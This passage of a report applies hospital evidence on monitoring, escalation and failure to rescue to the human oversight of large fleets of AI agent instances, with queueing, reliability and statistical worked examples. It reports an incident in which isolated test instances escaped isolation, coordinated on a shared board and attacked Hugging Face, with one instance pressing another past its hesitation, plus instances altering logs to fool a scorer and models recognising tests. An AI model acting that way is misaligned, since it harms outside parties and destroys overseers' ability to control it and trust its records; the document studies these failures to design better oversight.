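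A company can make a first estimate of how many instances one person can watch from three quantities: the alarms each instance raises per hour (a), the handling time per alarm in hours (S) and the longest acceptable average wait in hours (D). Under the queueing formula, the overseer can be busy for at most D/(D + S) of the time. Dividing that share by a × S gives the maximum number of instances.

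| Alarms per instance | Handling time | Acceptable average wait | Maximum time busy | Instances per overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One every 2 hours | 3 min | 30 s | 14% | 5 |
| One every 2 hours | 3 min | 3 min | 50% | 20 |
| One every 2 hours | 3 min | 12 min | 80% | 32 |
| One every 4 hours | 3 min | 3 min | 50% | 40 |
| One every 2 hours | 90 s | 3 min | 67% | 53 |

Halving the alarm rate doubles the number of instances one person can watch. Halving the time spent handling each alarm increases that number even more, because each alarm takes less work and also delays the ones behind it less. Clearer alarms may therefore help as much as fewer alarms, provided that overseers do not become faster by being careless.

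Some delays can be dangerously long even when the average is short, so a deadline is often a better target. Suppose harm becomes irreversible after ten minutes, and the company wants overseers to start on 95% of alarms by then. If each alarm takes three minutes to handle, each overseer can be busy only about 39% of the time. If each instance raises one alarm every two hours, one overseer can watch 15 instances.

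These numbers are upper limits, because the formula counts only the time an alarm spends waiting behind other alarms. The two watchers in Baltimore together received about 14 alerts an hour. If each alert took 30 seconds and alerts arrived at random, each watcher would have been busy with them only 6% of the time, and both would almost never have been busy at once. Yet 26% of the alerts for suspected lethal rhythms went to nurses' phones because no watcher had intercepted them within 15 seconds. The watchers let some through deliberately, but they may have missed others while on the phone or looking at another screen.

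If the nurse did not acknowledge an alert in time, the hospital's system sent it to the nurse in charge of the ward, and then to the nurse in charge of the monitoring station. A company could use a similar sequence of deadlines for alerts about an AI instance, and pause the instance if nobody answers.

An overseer may also exceed the alarm budget before the queue becomes too long. In the table, an overseer of 32 instances would handle 128 alarms in an eight-hour shift, and Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands more often after 50 requests. Scheduled reviews, breaks and handovers further reduce the time available.

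No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to oversee different numbers of software agents. Yan's participants, for example, supervised one assistant each. A company could adapt Segall's laboratory design by randomly assigning its overseers to 10, 20 or 40 instances and planting harmless simulated failures in the logs. It would need about 80 planted failures in each group for an 80% chance of distinguishing an 80% detection rate from a 60% one, and more if the same few overseers saw most of the failures.

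## Failure to rescue and the response to an alarm

An overseer who reaches an alarm in time still has to get the problem stopped. Hospitals measure this last stage by the failure-to-rescue rate, which is the share of patients with a treatable complication who then die. By extension, an AI company fails to rescue when an AI failure that someone could have stopped causes serious harm.

### Similar complication rates, different death rates

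Silber and colleagues introduced the measure in 1992. According to *Post-Operative Care of the Cancer Patient*, they studied about 6,000 operations to remove the gallbladder or prostate and found that deaths among patients with complications depended more on the hospital than on the patient. They also argued, according to *Failure to rescue following anatomical lung resection*, that patients' own characteristics determine who gets a complication. If both claims are right, a hospital's complication rate mostly reflects whom it operates on, and its failure-to-rescue rate reflects how well it responds to complications.

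*Variation in hospital mortality associated with inpatient surgery* (Ghaferi, Birkmeyer and Dimick, 2009) examined 84,730 patients who had general or vascular surgery between 2005 and 2007. It ranked the hospitals by risk-adjusted death rate and divided them into five groups. The table compares the groups with the lowest and highest death rates.

| | Very low mortality | Very high mortality |
|---|---|---|
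| Death after surgery | 3.5% | 6.9% |
| Any complication | 26.9% | 24.6% |
| Major complication | 16.2% | 18.2% |
| Death among patients with a major complication | 12.5% | 21.4% |

Out of 1,000 patients in the worst group, about 182 had a major complication and 39 of those died. About 35 would have died if the group had matched the best group's complication rate, and 23 if it had instead matched the best group's death rate after complications. Better rescue would therefore have saved about four times as many of these patients as better prevention.

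The same arithmetic shows a limit of the finding. Subtracting these deaths from the totals leaves about 30 deaths per 1,000 patients in the worst group and 15 in the best, all among patients with no recorded major complication. That is nearly half of the gap between the groups. Some of these patients may have died after a minor complication, and others may have had a major one that nobody recorded. (The published rates may include adjustments, so these sums are approximate.)

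Ranking hospitals by deaths also makes this result somewhat more likely. Some hospitals end up in the worst group partly because more patients died by chance, which raises the death rate after complications without raising the number of complications.

The most common objection to failure-to-rescue rates is that they depend on what counts as a complication. Suppose two hospitals each have 100 patients with serious complications, and 20 die at each. If one hospital also records 60 patients with mild complications, none of whom die, its failure-to-rescue rate is 12.5% instead of 20%, even though it has saved no more lives. Researchers have not agreed on a list of complications. *Failure-to-rescue in surgical practice* cites a review of 295 studies that used 131 different complications, with a median of 10 per study. The US agency AHRQ uses only six groups, such as pneumonia, sepsis and acute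 kidney failure, according to *Trends and Variations in the Rates of Hospital Complications*. Recording more mild complications probably does not explain much of Ghaferi and colleagues' result, because the best hospitals recorded slightly fewer major complications than the worst.

Case mix is harder to dismiss, because a frail patient is more likely than a fit one to die of the same pneumonia, however good the hospital is. Statistical adjustment helps, but the result can depend on what researchers adjust for. *Hospital Teaching Status and Patients’ Outcomes After Colon Cancer Surgery* did not find a clearly lower failure-to-rescue rate in Dutch teaching hospitals than in general hospitals after adjusting for the patients and the year. When it also adjusted for the number of patients each hospital treated, the odds of failure to rescue were 37% lower in teaching hospitals. Both results can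 be correct, because the second compares teaching hospitals only with equally busy general hospitals.

An AI company that tracks its own failure-to-rescue rate will face both problems. It could lower the rate without improving oversight by counting every trivial slip as a rescued failure. If it learns of failures only from the damage they do, the rate will be close to 100%, because it never counts the ones that someone caught early. And a team whose instances can send payments will have fewer chances to rescue than a team whose instances draft reports, so comparing the two teams' rates would be a poor way to judge their overseers.

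### Nurse staffing and the response to high scores

A hospital's ability to rescue patients may depend partly on how many patients each nurse has. *Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction* (Aiken et al., 2002) compared surgical patients at 168 hospitals in Pennsylvania. Each extra patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds of failure to rescue (95% confidence interval 2% to 11%). At that rate, the odds would be about 31% higher with eight patients per nurse than with four. Hospitals that employ more nurses may also be better in other ways, so staffing may not be the whole cause.

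Smith, Redfern and colleagues (2020) looked more directly at the response in *The association between nurse staffing levels and a failure to respond*. They used three years of records from 32 wards at one hospital in the south of England, including about 114,500 NEWS values above 7. The hospital's rules required a doctor to see patients with these scores within 30 minutes, but the electronic records did not include doctors' visits. The researchers therefore counted a failure to respond if, four hours later, the patient's score had not fallen below 7 and the patient had neither gone to intensive care nor started end-of-life care.

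By that definition, staff responded to only 50% of these scores. The other half may include cases in which a doctor came within minutes and started the right treatment, but the patient was still very ill four hours later.

Each extra hour of registered nursing per patient per day was associated with 2% fewer failures to respond (confidence interval 1% to 4%). The wards averaged 4.75 such hours, so one more hour would have been about a fifth more nursing and would have cut the failure rate only from roughly 50% to 49%. For scores above 6, with a limit of 16 hours, the researchers found no association.

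More hours from nursing assistants had no clear effect. The estimate was 1% fewer failures per hour, with a confidence interval from 4% fewer to 1% more. Smith and colleagues conclude that assistants did not substitute for registered nurses, but the data hardly distinguish the two groups. Registered nurses may still matter more, since an assistant usually has to consult one before anything happens. Similarly, people overseeing AI probably prevent more harm if they can act on a problem than if they can only report it, but this study is weak evidence for that.

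### The MERIT trial of emergency teams

The MERIT trial is the largest test of medical emergency teams, an early form of rapid response team. In *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*, Hillman, Chen, Cretikos and colleagues (2005) describe randomly assigning 12 Australian hospitals to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as usual. The main outcome was the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care over six months. Staff at the hospitals with teams made more emergency calls, but neither the main outcome nor its components differed between the groups.

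The teams may have made no difference because staff often did not call them. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* (Difonzo, 2019), a review of 31 studies, reports that staff had called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the calling criteria before going to intensive care. For several patients, the first recorded sign of trouble came less than 15 minutes before the event, which left little time to help.

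If a team prevents a fifth of the bad outcomes among the patients it reaches, and it reaches 30% of those who need it, the hospital's total falls by only 6%. *Do medical emergency teams improve the outcomes of in-hospital patients?*, a commentary on the trial, notes that 23 hospitals may have been too few to detect a difference. A fall of 6% would have been especially hard to detect. MERIT therefore shows that setting up a team did not produce a large benefit within six months, but it is much weaker evidence about what a team can do for a patient once someone calls it.

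Later meta-analyses are more favourable. Difonzo cites three that found fewer cardiac arrests outside intensive care and fewer hospital deaths after hospitals introduced rapid response systems, but no evident effect on intensive care admissions. Most of the pooled studies compared hospitals before and after the change, so they have the same weakness as most studies of NEWS. The randomised Belgian trial found no clear benefit.

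### Why staff do not call

In nine of the studies Difonzo reviewed, staff called late or not at all for 21% to 57% of patients who met the criteria. The delays ranged from 15 minutes to 24 hours.

Deference to doctors is a common reason nurses don't call the emergency team. In one survey, 72% of nurses said they would call the ward doctor first, as did 76% in a Canadian survey. In another study, 62% of nurses named the covering doctor as the main barrier to calling the team. Fewer nurses cited fear of criticism (15% in the Canadian survey), though they may be reluctant to admit to it.

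Staff confidence matters at least as much. In a study by Shearer and colleagues, the most common explanation for not calling the team (52%) was that staff believed the situation was under control. Sometimes they must have been right, since many patients recover with ordinary ward care. But their judgement may be wrong, and if they don't call, nobody else checks it. Seniority does not solve this, since in one study 29% of doctors' calls were late, compared with 18% of nurses' calls.

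More monitoring does not solve it either. In a study by Tirkkonen and colleagues, wards with automated monitors recorded vital signs more completely than ordinary wards. Yet among patients who had a serious event, staff had more often failed to act on earlier warning signs if the patient was on an automated monitor (81% against 53%). The monitors probably recorded warning signs that ordinary wards would have missed, which gave staff more chances to fail. Still, calls did not increase to match the extra readings.

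Patients whose calls came late died more often in every study that compared deaths. In one, 62% died within 30 days after a late call, compared with 42% after a prompt one. The gap probably exaggerates the harm of waiting. Patients who get better during the delay never need a late call, so the late group contains only people who stayed ill, while the prompt group includes some who would have recovered anyway.

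Hospitals can reduce late calls. One hospital cut them from 40% to 22% in the five years after it introduced a team. At the Californian hospital that Sebat and colleagues studied, nurses had to call the team whenever a patient had two or more of eight listed signs. They called it 88 times per 1,000 admissions, which the researchers describe as a very high rate. The calls do not seem to have been frivolous, since the team did something for 92% of the patients in the analysis, and half of them went to intensive care. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many patients the rule saved.

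### Martha's Rule

All of these arrangements depend on staff deciding to call. In England, Martha's Rule lets patients and families call for a review from a different team. Staff can get the same review if they think colleagues are not responding to a patient's decline. Under the scheme, staff also ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse.

NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) counts 13,481 calls between September 2024 and March 2026.

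| Caller | Calls | Calls about acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 (29%) |
| Patient | 1,862 | 369 (20%) |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 (60%) |

Staff were right about deterioration twice as often as families, but families identified more than twice as many cases through their calls. Of the 4,336 calls about acute deterioration, 574 led to a transfer, for example to intensive care or a specialist ward, and 1,930 led to another change in treatment. These two groups made up 19% of all calls. Many of the other calls were about problems such as delayed medicines or poor communication, so they were not necessarily wasted.

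Since June 2025, hospitals have also reported whether the patient's early warning score would have triggered escalation without the call. In 81% of the deterioration calls with a recorded score, it would not have, and 69% of those calls led to a transfer or a change in treatment. NHS England fairly concludes that the rule finds patients the score would miss. But the 81% does not measure how often the score misses deterioration, because staff usually respond to a high score, and the family then has less reason to call.

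The remaining 439 calls are closer to failure to rescue. The score was already high enough to trigger escalation, yet someone still called, and 82% of the calls led to a transfer or a change in treatment. Help may already have been on its way in some cases, but in others the hospital had the warning and had not acted on it.

Calls to the line have not overwhelmed hospital staff so far. In March 2026 there were 1,180 calls across 216 reporting sites, or five or six per site, in a health service with about 1.5 million admissions a month. Calls are rising. Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports a record 1,678 calls in July 2026 and more than 19,000 in total. It also reports that the NHS will extend the rule to all emergency departments by March 2028, after a pilot at seven trusts that needed no extra clinical staff. The pilot produced only 69 calls in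 about six months, so it barely tested the workload.

Nobody has yet shown that the rule saves lives. The figures have no comparison group, and a change in treatment may be anything from emergency surgery to a blood test. NIHR's *National Martha's Rule Summative Evaluation* will examine patient outcomes, costs, workload and unintended consequences. NHS trusts will not wait for its results, because their contract requires all three parts of the scheme to be in place by 31 March 2027, according to NHS England's *Martha's Rule* core standards.

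### Rescue as a chain of steps

Surgeons sometimes summarise rescue as "recognize, relay, react". For AI it helps to divide the reaction in two, because the person who answers may not be the person who can stop the instance. The expected number of harmful failures is then:

harmful failures = failures × (1 − chance of rescue)

chance of rescue = noticing × escalating × answering × stopping

Each factor is the chance that a step succeeds in time, given that the steps before it did. If every step succeeds 90% of the time, 66% of failures are rescued. The table shows how the rescue rate changes when one or more steps get better or worse.

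| Noticing | Escalating | Answering | Stopping | Failures rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 66% |
| 99% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 72% |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 81% |
| 90% | 30% | 90% | 90% | 22% |
| 100% | 30% | 90% | 90% | 24% |
| 90% | 60% | 90% | 90% | 44% |

The last three rows use the 30% call rate from MERIT as an example of a weak step. A perfect monitor would raise the share of failures rescued by only two percentage points, whereas doubling the escalation rate would double that share. An extra percentage point always raises the share most at the weakest step, so a company that spends its whole budget on better monitors may be improving the wrong step.

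Multiplying the steps' success rates gives the wrong answer if the company measures each step on a different set of cases. All four steps may succeed on an obvious failure, while several fail on a subtle one. If each step succeeds on 90% of all failures, the share rescued could be anywhere from 60% to 90%, depending on whether the steps fail on different cases or on the same ones. The company can avoid this problem by following the same failures through all four steps.

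A company can also remove steps. If software pauses an instance as soon as a monitor flags it, nobody has to escalate or answer the alarm. If the two remaining steps each succeed 90% of the time, both succeed 81% of the time. This also causes more mistaken pauses.

### Organising rescue for AI instances

Most of the reasons hospital staff do not call for help involve rank, confidence and embarrassment. These reasons probably apply to overseers of AI too, assuming that stopping an AI instance carries similar social risks. An overseer who stops one interrupts a colleague's work and may look foolish if nothing was wrong.

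The company should therefore name the people who may stop an instance without asking anyone, including every overseer on duty. Managers should not hold a mistaken stop against someone who had a reason for it. Some instances do work that is dangerous to interrupt, such as moving data between two live systems. For these, the company can define a partial stop in advance, for example one that lets the current transfer finish but blocks new ones. If the team that runs an instance insists everything is under control, the overseer should be able to get a decision from a different team, as hospital staff can under Martha's Rule.

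The company should measure the time from the first sign of trouble to the moment the instance can do no more harm. The first sign usually comes before the first flag, so someone has to find it in the log afterwards. Suppose an instance first tries to open files outside its task at 10:00. A monitor flags it at 10:12, an overseer opens the flag at 10:20, and an engineer cuts off its access at 10:31. The time to stop is 31 minutes, though counting from the flag would give only 19. Of the 31 minutes, 12 passed before the flag, 8 in the queue and 11 in finding someone who could cut off access. Letting the overseer cut off access might remove most of the last 11. The company should keep counting until any other instances that the first one started have stopped too.

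Smith and colleagues had to guess at the response from patients' later scores because nobody had recorded when the doctor came. AI companies can use software to record all these times automatically.

Real emergencies may be too rare to show whether the arrangements work, so the company should test them with drills. In a drill, staff simulate a failure without warning, sometimes at night, and the overseer has to stop a test instance that has the same tools and permissions as a real one. Drills can reveal an expired password or an on-call engineer who does not pick up the phone. The company needs many drills to show that failures are rare, because after 20 successes in 20 drills, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

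Users and outsiders should also be able to trigger a review. A user knows what they asked for and may notice that an instance is doing something else, even when the monitored commands all look ordinary. Outsiders matter because some users want the harmful result and will not report it. Someone who receives threatening emails from an instance, or runs a website that it is overloading, may be the only person with a reason to complain. Such people need a contact they can find easily, and their reports should go to someone outside the team that runs the instance.

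The low number of Martha's Rule calls is weak evidence about how many reports a company would get. Relatives have to telephone a hospital about a person they care about, whereas anyone can fill in a web form in seconds, including people who want to disrupt a competitor's service. The company may have to sort the reports before overseers see them. It should check a sample of those it discards, since the hospital figures show that a source can be wrong most of the time and still find more cases than any other.

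Stopping an instance does not repair what it has already done. On a ward, rescue means treating the complication, and an AI company likewise needs a way to repair the damage. If repair is a fifth step that also succeeds 90% of the time, the full chain fully rescues 59% of failures. The company can plan repairs when it grants a permission. Before an instance may change a database, staff should have restored that database from a backup at least once and timed it. Before it may use a password or access key, they should know how to replace that credential everywhere it is used. If it can send messages or payments, someone must be responsible for contacting the recipients and compensating anyone who lost money. If nobody can describe a workable repair, as with a leaked medical record, the company should require approval before the action or withhold the permission.

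## Where AI instances differ from patients

Patients on a ward mostly deteriorate for separate reasons. One patient's pneumonia does not make a heart attack in the next bed more likely. But AI instances running the same model with the same instructions can all fail for the same reason on the same day. They also differ from patients in how fast they do harm, what records they leave, how they behave when tested, how easily their failures go uncounted, and the consequences of stopping them. Some of these differences make oversight harder than the hospital evidence suggests, and some make it easier.

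### Failures with a shared cause

Suppose each of N instances has a probability p of failing on a given day. If failures are independent, the number of failures has a variance of Np(1 − p). If the failures of any two instances have a correlation of c, each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of cp(1 − p), and the total becomes:

variance = Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)c)

With 1,000 instances and p = 0.001, the company should expect one failure a day whatever the correlation, but at c = 0.01 the standard deviation rises from 1 to about 3.3. Even this small correlation means that once one instance has failed, the chance that any other given instance has failed too is 1.1% instead of 0.1%. The last two columns of the table also assume that the shared risk varies from day to day according to a beta distribution, a common choice for such models.

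| Correlation | Standard deviation | Other failures to expect once one is found | Days with no failure | Days with ten or more failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 37% | Fewer than 1 in a million |
| 0.001 | 1.4 | 2 | 50% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 3.3 | 11 | 79% | 1 in 36 |

When failures are correlated across a fleet of AI instances, there are more quiet days and occasional very bad ones. At c = 0.01, about one week in five passes without a failure, compared with one in 1,000 if failures are independent, so a quiet week is much weaker evidence of safety. Correlation also makes alarms come in bursts, so any staffing ratio based on an average alarm rate is less reliable. It does not affect the evidence on how a person responds to each alarm.

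Nobody appears to have published a value of c for a working fleet, but one incident shows how strongly instances can fail together. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 instances that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages on a shared board. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined it.

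The instances had a common problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks they discussed on the board came from a set of 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The instances also influenced each other. One hesitated because it had no authorisation to attack a real company, then carried on after another told it to go ahead. Infections likewise spread from a common source, such as a contaminated medicine, or from one patient to another. The formula covers both cases, but a company has to remove a common source, whereas it can limit spread by cutting off contact between instances.

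The 90% covers only instances already on the board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, and most of the activity came from an unusually persistent model that OpenAI had not released. It is therefore not an estimate for ordinary fleets. Some instances refused to take part. OpenAI also found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT.

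Using different models for the work and for the monitoring should reduce the risk of shared failures. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) rates that risk highest when all the agents run on the same base model. But models from different developers still have similar designs and overlapping training data. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answers more often than chance.

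Long before language models, Knight and Leveson found that programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because programmers with similar training make similar mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat of their experiment with 48 programs written by five coding agents using 23 models, which also found substantial shared failure. It adds that more capable models make more correlated errors.

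Some figures overstate how much AI models share the same flaws. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three developers' models on 568 forecasting questions. It defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising outcome pushes every sensible forecaster's error in the same direction. Forecasters with no flaws in common would also have correlated errors on this measure.

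### How hospitals find outbreaks

An early warning score assesses each patient separately, so it is a poor model for detecting shared failures. Outbreak surveillance is a better model because infection control staff look for patterns across patients. *Investigating and Treating a Corneal Ulcer Due to Extensively Drug-Resistant Pseudomonas aeruginosa* describes a patient who had a highly resistant eye infection three months before US health authorities warned about contaminated eye drops of the brand the patient had been using. The outbreak reached 18 states, according to *Combination Therapy of Cefiderocol and Polymyxin B Against Pseudomonas aeruginosa Keratitis Isolates*, but a clinic that saw only one case could not have recognised it alone.

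*A Trial of Automated Outbreak Detection to Reduce Hospital Pathogen Spread* (Baker, Septimus and colleagues, 2024) tested software that pools such signals within a hospital. The software takes each patient's first positive sample of each organism, if staff collected it more than two days after admission, and assigns it to the unit where the patient was two days before collection. It then compares recent cases in each unit, and in groups of related units, with the hospital's own figures for the previous two years. It raises an alert if chance alone would produce such a cluster less than once in 200 days. Two patients can be enough to trigger an alert for a rare organism, but a common organism requires more.

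Over 30 months, the software identified 647 outbreaks in 82 hospitals, while routine methods found 23. The two methods had nine outbreaks in common, and the software found seven of those first. Some of the 647 were probably coincidences, since 42% never grew beyond two patients. Still, staff seem to want these alerts. For *Automated Outbreak Detection of Hospital-Associated Pathogens*, Baker, Yokoe and colleagues showed staff at 43 hospitals 230 past clusters. The staff had known about only 10% but would have wanted an alert for 81%.

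The trial sent alerts to half the hospitals and recorded them without sending them for the rest. Relative to earlier years, hospitals that received alerts had 0.78 times as many further cases per outbreak as the others, but the confidence interval (0.40 to 1.52) is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm. Covid-19 arrived a third of the way through, and many infection control teams said they were too busy to respond properly. Before the pandemic the ratio was 0.36 (0.13 to 0.99), but the researchers chose that comparison afterwards.

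A company can pool weak flags in the same way by grouping instances that share a model version, a set of instructions, a tool or a web page they have read. Suppose 40 instances use a new tool, and a monitor normally raises a minor flag on 1% of instances a day. The group would have four flags in one day by chance about once in 1,500 days. But if the company checks 50 such groups every day, this would happen in one of them about once a month, so the company should not treat four flags as an outbreak. Five flags would occur by chance in any of the 50 groups only about once in 400 days, which would pass the hospitals' threshold even if none of the five flags was serious enough to escalate by itself.

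Hospitals can also look for a common source by comparing the bacteria's genomes. Sundermann, Griffith and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time Whole Genome Sequencing Surveillance*, describe two years of weekly sequencing at a hospital in Pittsburgh. They found 173 clusters of closely related infections, and in 114 of them they identified a ward, worker or piece of equipment that the patients had in common. Each outbreak from a shared endoscope stopped at two patients. Staff acted on the route of transmission in 101 outbreaks, and in 94 of those the infection stopped spreading by that route. The study had no comparison group, and Baker's trial suggests that many small clusters end without help.

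Results in the same programme took nine days on average, according to *Methods for cost-efficient, whole genome sequencing surveillance for enhanced detection of outbreaks*. Software can compare the set-ups of two failed AI instances in seconds, so a company should be able to trace a common source much faster, provided someone first connects the failures.

At OpenAI, nobody did so in time. In late May, one team saw an instance using a message board and instances reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the board, but they decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says the leaders handling a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board. These signs look clearer in hindsight, but several people had parts of the evidence when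 the attack was still days away.

### Finding a shared fault by random review

Shared faults also have an advantage for overseers, who can find a fault anywhere it appears. If a fault is present in 1% of sessions, the chance that n random reviews all miss it is 0.99^n, so about 300 reviews will find it with 95% probability, whether the fleet runs 3,000 sessions a day or 3 million. Once staff understand the fault, they may be able to correct it in every instance at once, whereas doctors have to treat each patient's pneumonia separately.

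The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise the fault whenever they see it. If they recognise it only half the time, they need about 600 reviews. If the fault occurs in only 0.1% of sessions, they need about 3,000 even if they recognise it every time. Reviewers must also find out that other instances share the fault, for example by searching their logs for the same pattern. Otherwise they will correct one instance and leave the rest.

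The harm from a fault grows with the size of the fleet, even though the number of reviews needed to find it does not. In a fleet with 3 million sessions a day, a fault in 1% of them affects 30,000 sessions on the day a reviewer finds it. A large fleet can also have serious faults that are too rare to find practically through random review. A one-in-a-million fault would appear in about three sessions a day, and finding it with 95% probability would take about 3 million random reviews. For such faults, a company has to rely on monitors, user reports and limits on what instances can do.

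### Harm within seconds

Patients often give hours of warning, as Jensen and colleagues found in people recovering from surgery. An AI instance can delete files or send money in one step, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents act faster than people can meaningfully review their actions.

If reviews happen every T seconds and a failure does its damage in d seconds, the chance that a review falls within that time is d/T, as long as d is shorter than T. With hourly reviews and damage that takes ten seconds, the chance is one in 360. To catch even half of such failures, an overseer would have to review the instance every 20 seconds. Hospital evidence on how often to check patients therefore doesn't help with these failures. The company has to prevent them by withholding permission for the action or requiring a check before it.

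Some AI failures take days. The instances in the July incident set up their main message board on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, so a competent daily review could have caught them before the break-in. The incident also shows why limits on permissions need monitoring. OpenAI had tried to isolate these instances from the internet and from each other, but they got around both restrictions.

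For slow failures, the square-root rule for dividing reviews still applies. The company can also respond faster than a hospital, since software can suspend an instance within seconds, while a hospital team may take several minutes just to reach the bedside.

### Records that software can read

A general ward usually has no record of a patient's vital signs between two sets of observations. A company can keep a nearly complete log of what each AI instance did, and software can read all of it. The company can also run an improved monitor on last month's logs, whereas a hospital cannot recover a blood pressure that nobody measured. The conclusion that long gaps between observations are a main reason for missing trouble therefore applies less strongly to AI oversight, where the scarce resource is the judgement to decide what a log means.

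METR's investigation shows how scarce reviewers' time can be. Three researchers had six days to examine about 1,300 very long logs and more than 70,000 messages and files. They delegated much of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000, to AI instances that they describe as often unreliable. The evidence on overloaded nurses therefore remains relevant, even though collecting data on AI instances doesn't require bedside visits.

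Logs can also be wrong. METR found that instances had altered parts of about 7% of the logs it examined. All the alterations it noticed were small tests, and the instances' stated aim was to fool an automated scorer, not people. But METR could have missed more skilful alterations. A company should store its logs where the instances cannot change them and compare the logs with independent records, such as those from the network or a payment provider.

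OpenAI's monitoring system did not cover the logs of the July evaluation. OpenAI says that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack. This estimate may be somewhat favourable, since OpenAI made it after learning what to look for.

### Behaviour under test

Patients do not alter their physiology to pass a check, although a nervous patient's blood pressure may rise when a nurse measures it. AI models, however, sometimes show signs of recognising a test. In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic reports that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. A model that mentions a test does not necessarily behave differently because of it, but testers can no longer assume that it would behave the same outside the test.

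If a model can recognise tests, this weakens conclusions based on staged tests much more than those based on ordinary work. Suppose a company runs 300 tests and finds no failures. It could normally be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 1%. But if the model recognised 80% of the tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 60 are informative, and the true rate in ordinary work could be almost 5%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider its results together with the findings on test awareness.

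A monitor that detects every staged failure may still miss real ones if the model behaves differently when it does not suspect a test. Random review of finished work avoids much of this problem, because the instance gets no sign that someone will later read that particular log. Drills that measure how quickly overseers respond are also less affected, since they test people.

### Harms that nobody counts

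Hospitals count deaths reliably but are much worse at counting less obvious harms. In Baker's trial, the hospitals without alerts were unaware of 96% of the outbreaks that the software had found in their records. Most AI harms are probably easy to miss, as those outbreaks were.

Users' ratings do not solve this problem. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of real conversations with Claude in which users gave favourable ratings to exchanges that had left their beliefs, values or actions less in line with reality. If a company trained its monitor to predict complaints or low ratings, the monitor would miss such cases.

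Missing outcomes can also make a monitor look better than it is. Suppose there are 100 harmful sessions and the monitor flags 50. Staff confirm all 50, but learn of only 10 of the other 50, through complaints. The monitor would appear to have caught 50 out of 60, a sensitivity of 83%, when the true figure is 50%.

Random review of unflagged sessions reduces the gap but does not close it, because reviewers miss failures too. To estimate how many they miss, a company can have two people review the same sample independently. Suppose the first finds 40 failures, the second finds 30, and 20 are the same. The second has found half of the first person's failures. If the second person also found half of all failures, those 30 are half of the total, which is about 60. Together they found 50, so both missed about 10. The true number is higher if some failures are hard for everyone to see. Ecologists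 use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations.

### The cost of stopping

Treating a patient who did not need it uses scarce staff and may cause harm, whereas pausing an AI instance usually only delays its work. This favours a lower threshold for pausing an instance than for calling an emergency team. If a pause costs $50 in lost work and would avert $9,000 of harm from a real failure, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of a real failure is above about 0.6%.

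Correlated failures can also justify pausing the whole fleet. Suppose staff confirm that one of 1,000 instances has failed, and pausing the other 999 would cost about $50,000. If failures are independent, staff should expect only one other failure, so a pause would prevent about $9,000 in harm, less than it costs. If the correlation between failures is 0.01, they should expect about 11 others, and a pause would prevent about $99,000 in harm. These estimates assume that the other failures have not yet caused their harm. If there is time, staff can check a few similar instances first, which costs much less than pausing the fleet.

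After the July incident, OpenAI paused part of its training of new models and reported significant costs and delays to its research. A paused instance may also leave work half done. A low threshold for pausing is therefore easier to sustain if software can pause an instance briefly and restart it without losing its work.

Because little is lost by stopping an AI instance, a pause can also be the default when staff are unsure. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, staff would have had to stop the evaluation after the 27 June alert, because the alert was real. The 30-minute limit is still far too long for failures that take seconds.

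## A worked oversight plan for 1,000 AI instances

Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI instances that write software, answer customers and process refunds. Its ten overseers each work eight hours a day, for a total of 80 overseer-hours a day. All the inputs in this example are invented, so a real company would need to redo the calculations with its own measurements.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Low-risk instances | 850, each with a risk weight of 1 |
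| Medium-risk instances | 130, each with a risk weight of 25 |
| High-risk instances | 20, each with a risk weight of 400 |
| Scheduled reviews | 60 overseer-hours a day, at five minutes a review |
| Alarms | 20 overseer-hours a day, at ten minutes an alarm |
| Actions by the whole fleet | 200,000 a day |

An instance's risk weight is its failure rate multiplied by the harm an unnoticed failure does per day. The units are arbitrary, so the harm figures below are useful only for comparing options.

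### Dividing the reviews

Sixty hours allow 720 reviews a day. Under the square-root rule, which minimises total harm when damage builds up steadily, the reviews per instance in the three tiers are in the ratio 1 to 5 to 20. Multiplying each figure by the number of instances in its tier gives 850 + 650 + 400 = 1,900 shares, so each share is 720/1,900, or about 0.38 reviews a day.

| Tier | Reviews per instance per day | Time between reviews | Reviews per day, whole tier | Expected harm | Expected harm under uniform review |
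|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.38 | 2.6 days | 322 | 1,122 | 590 |
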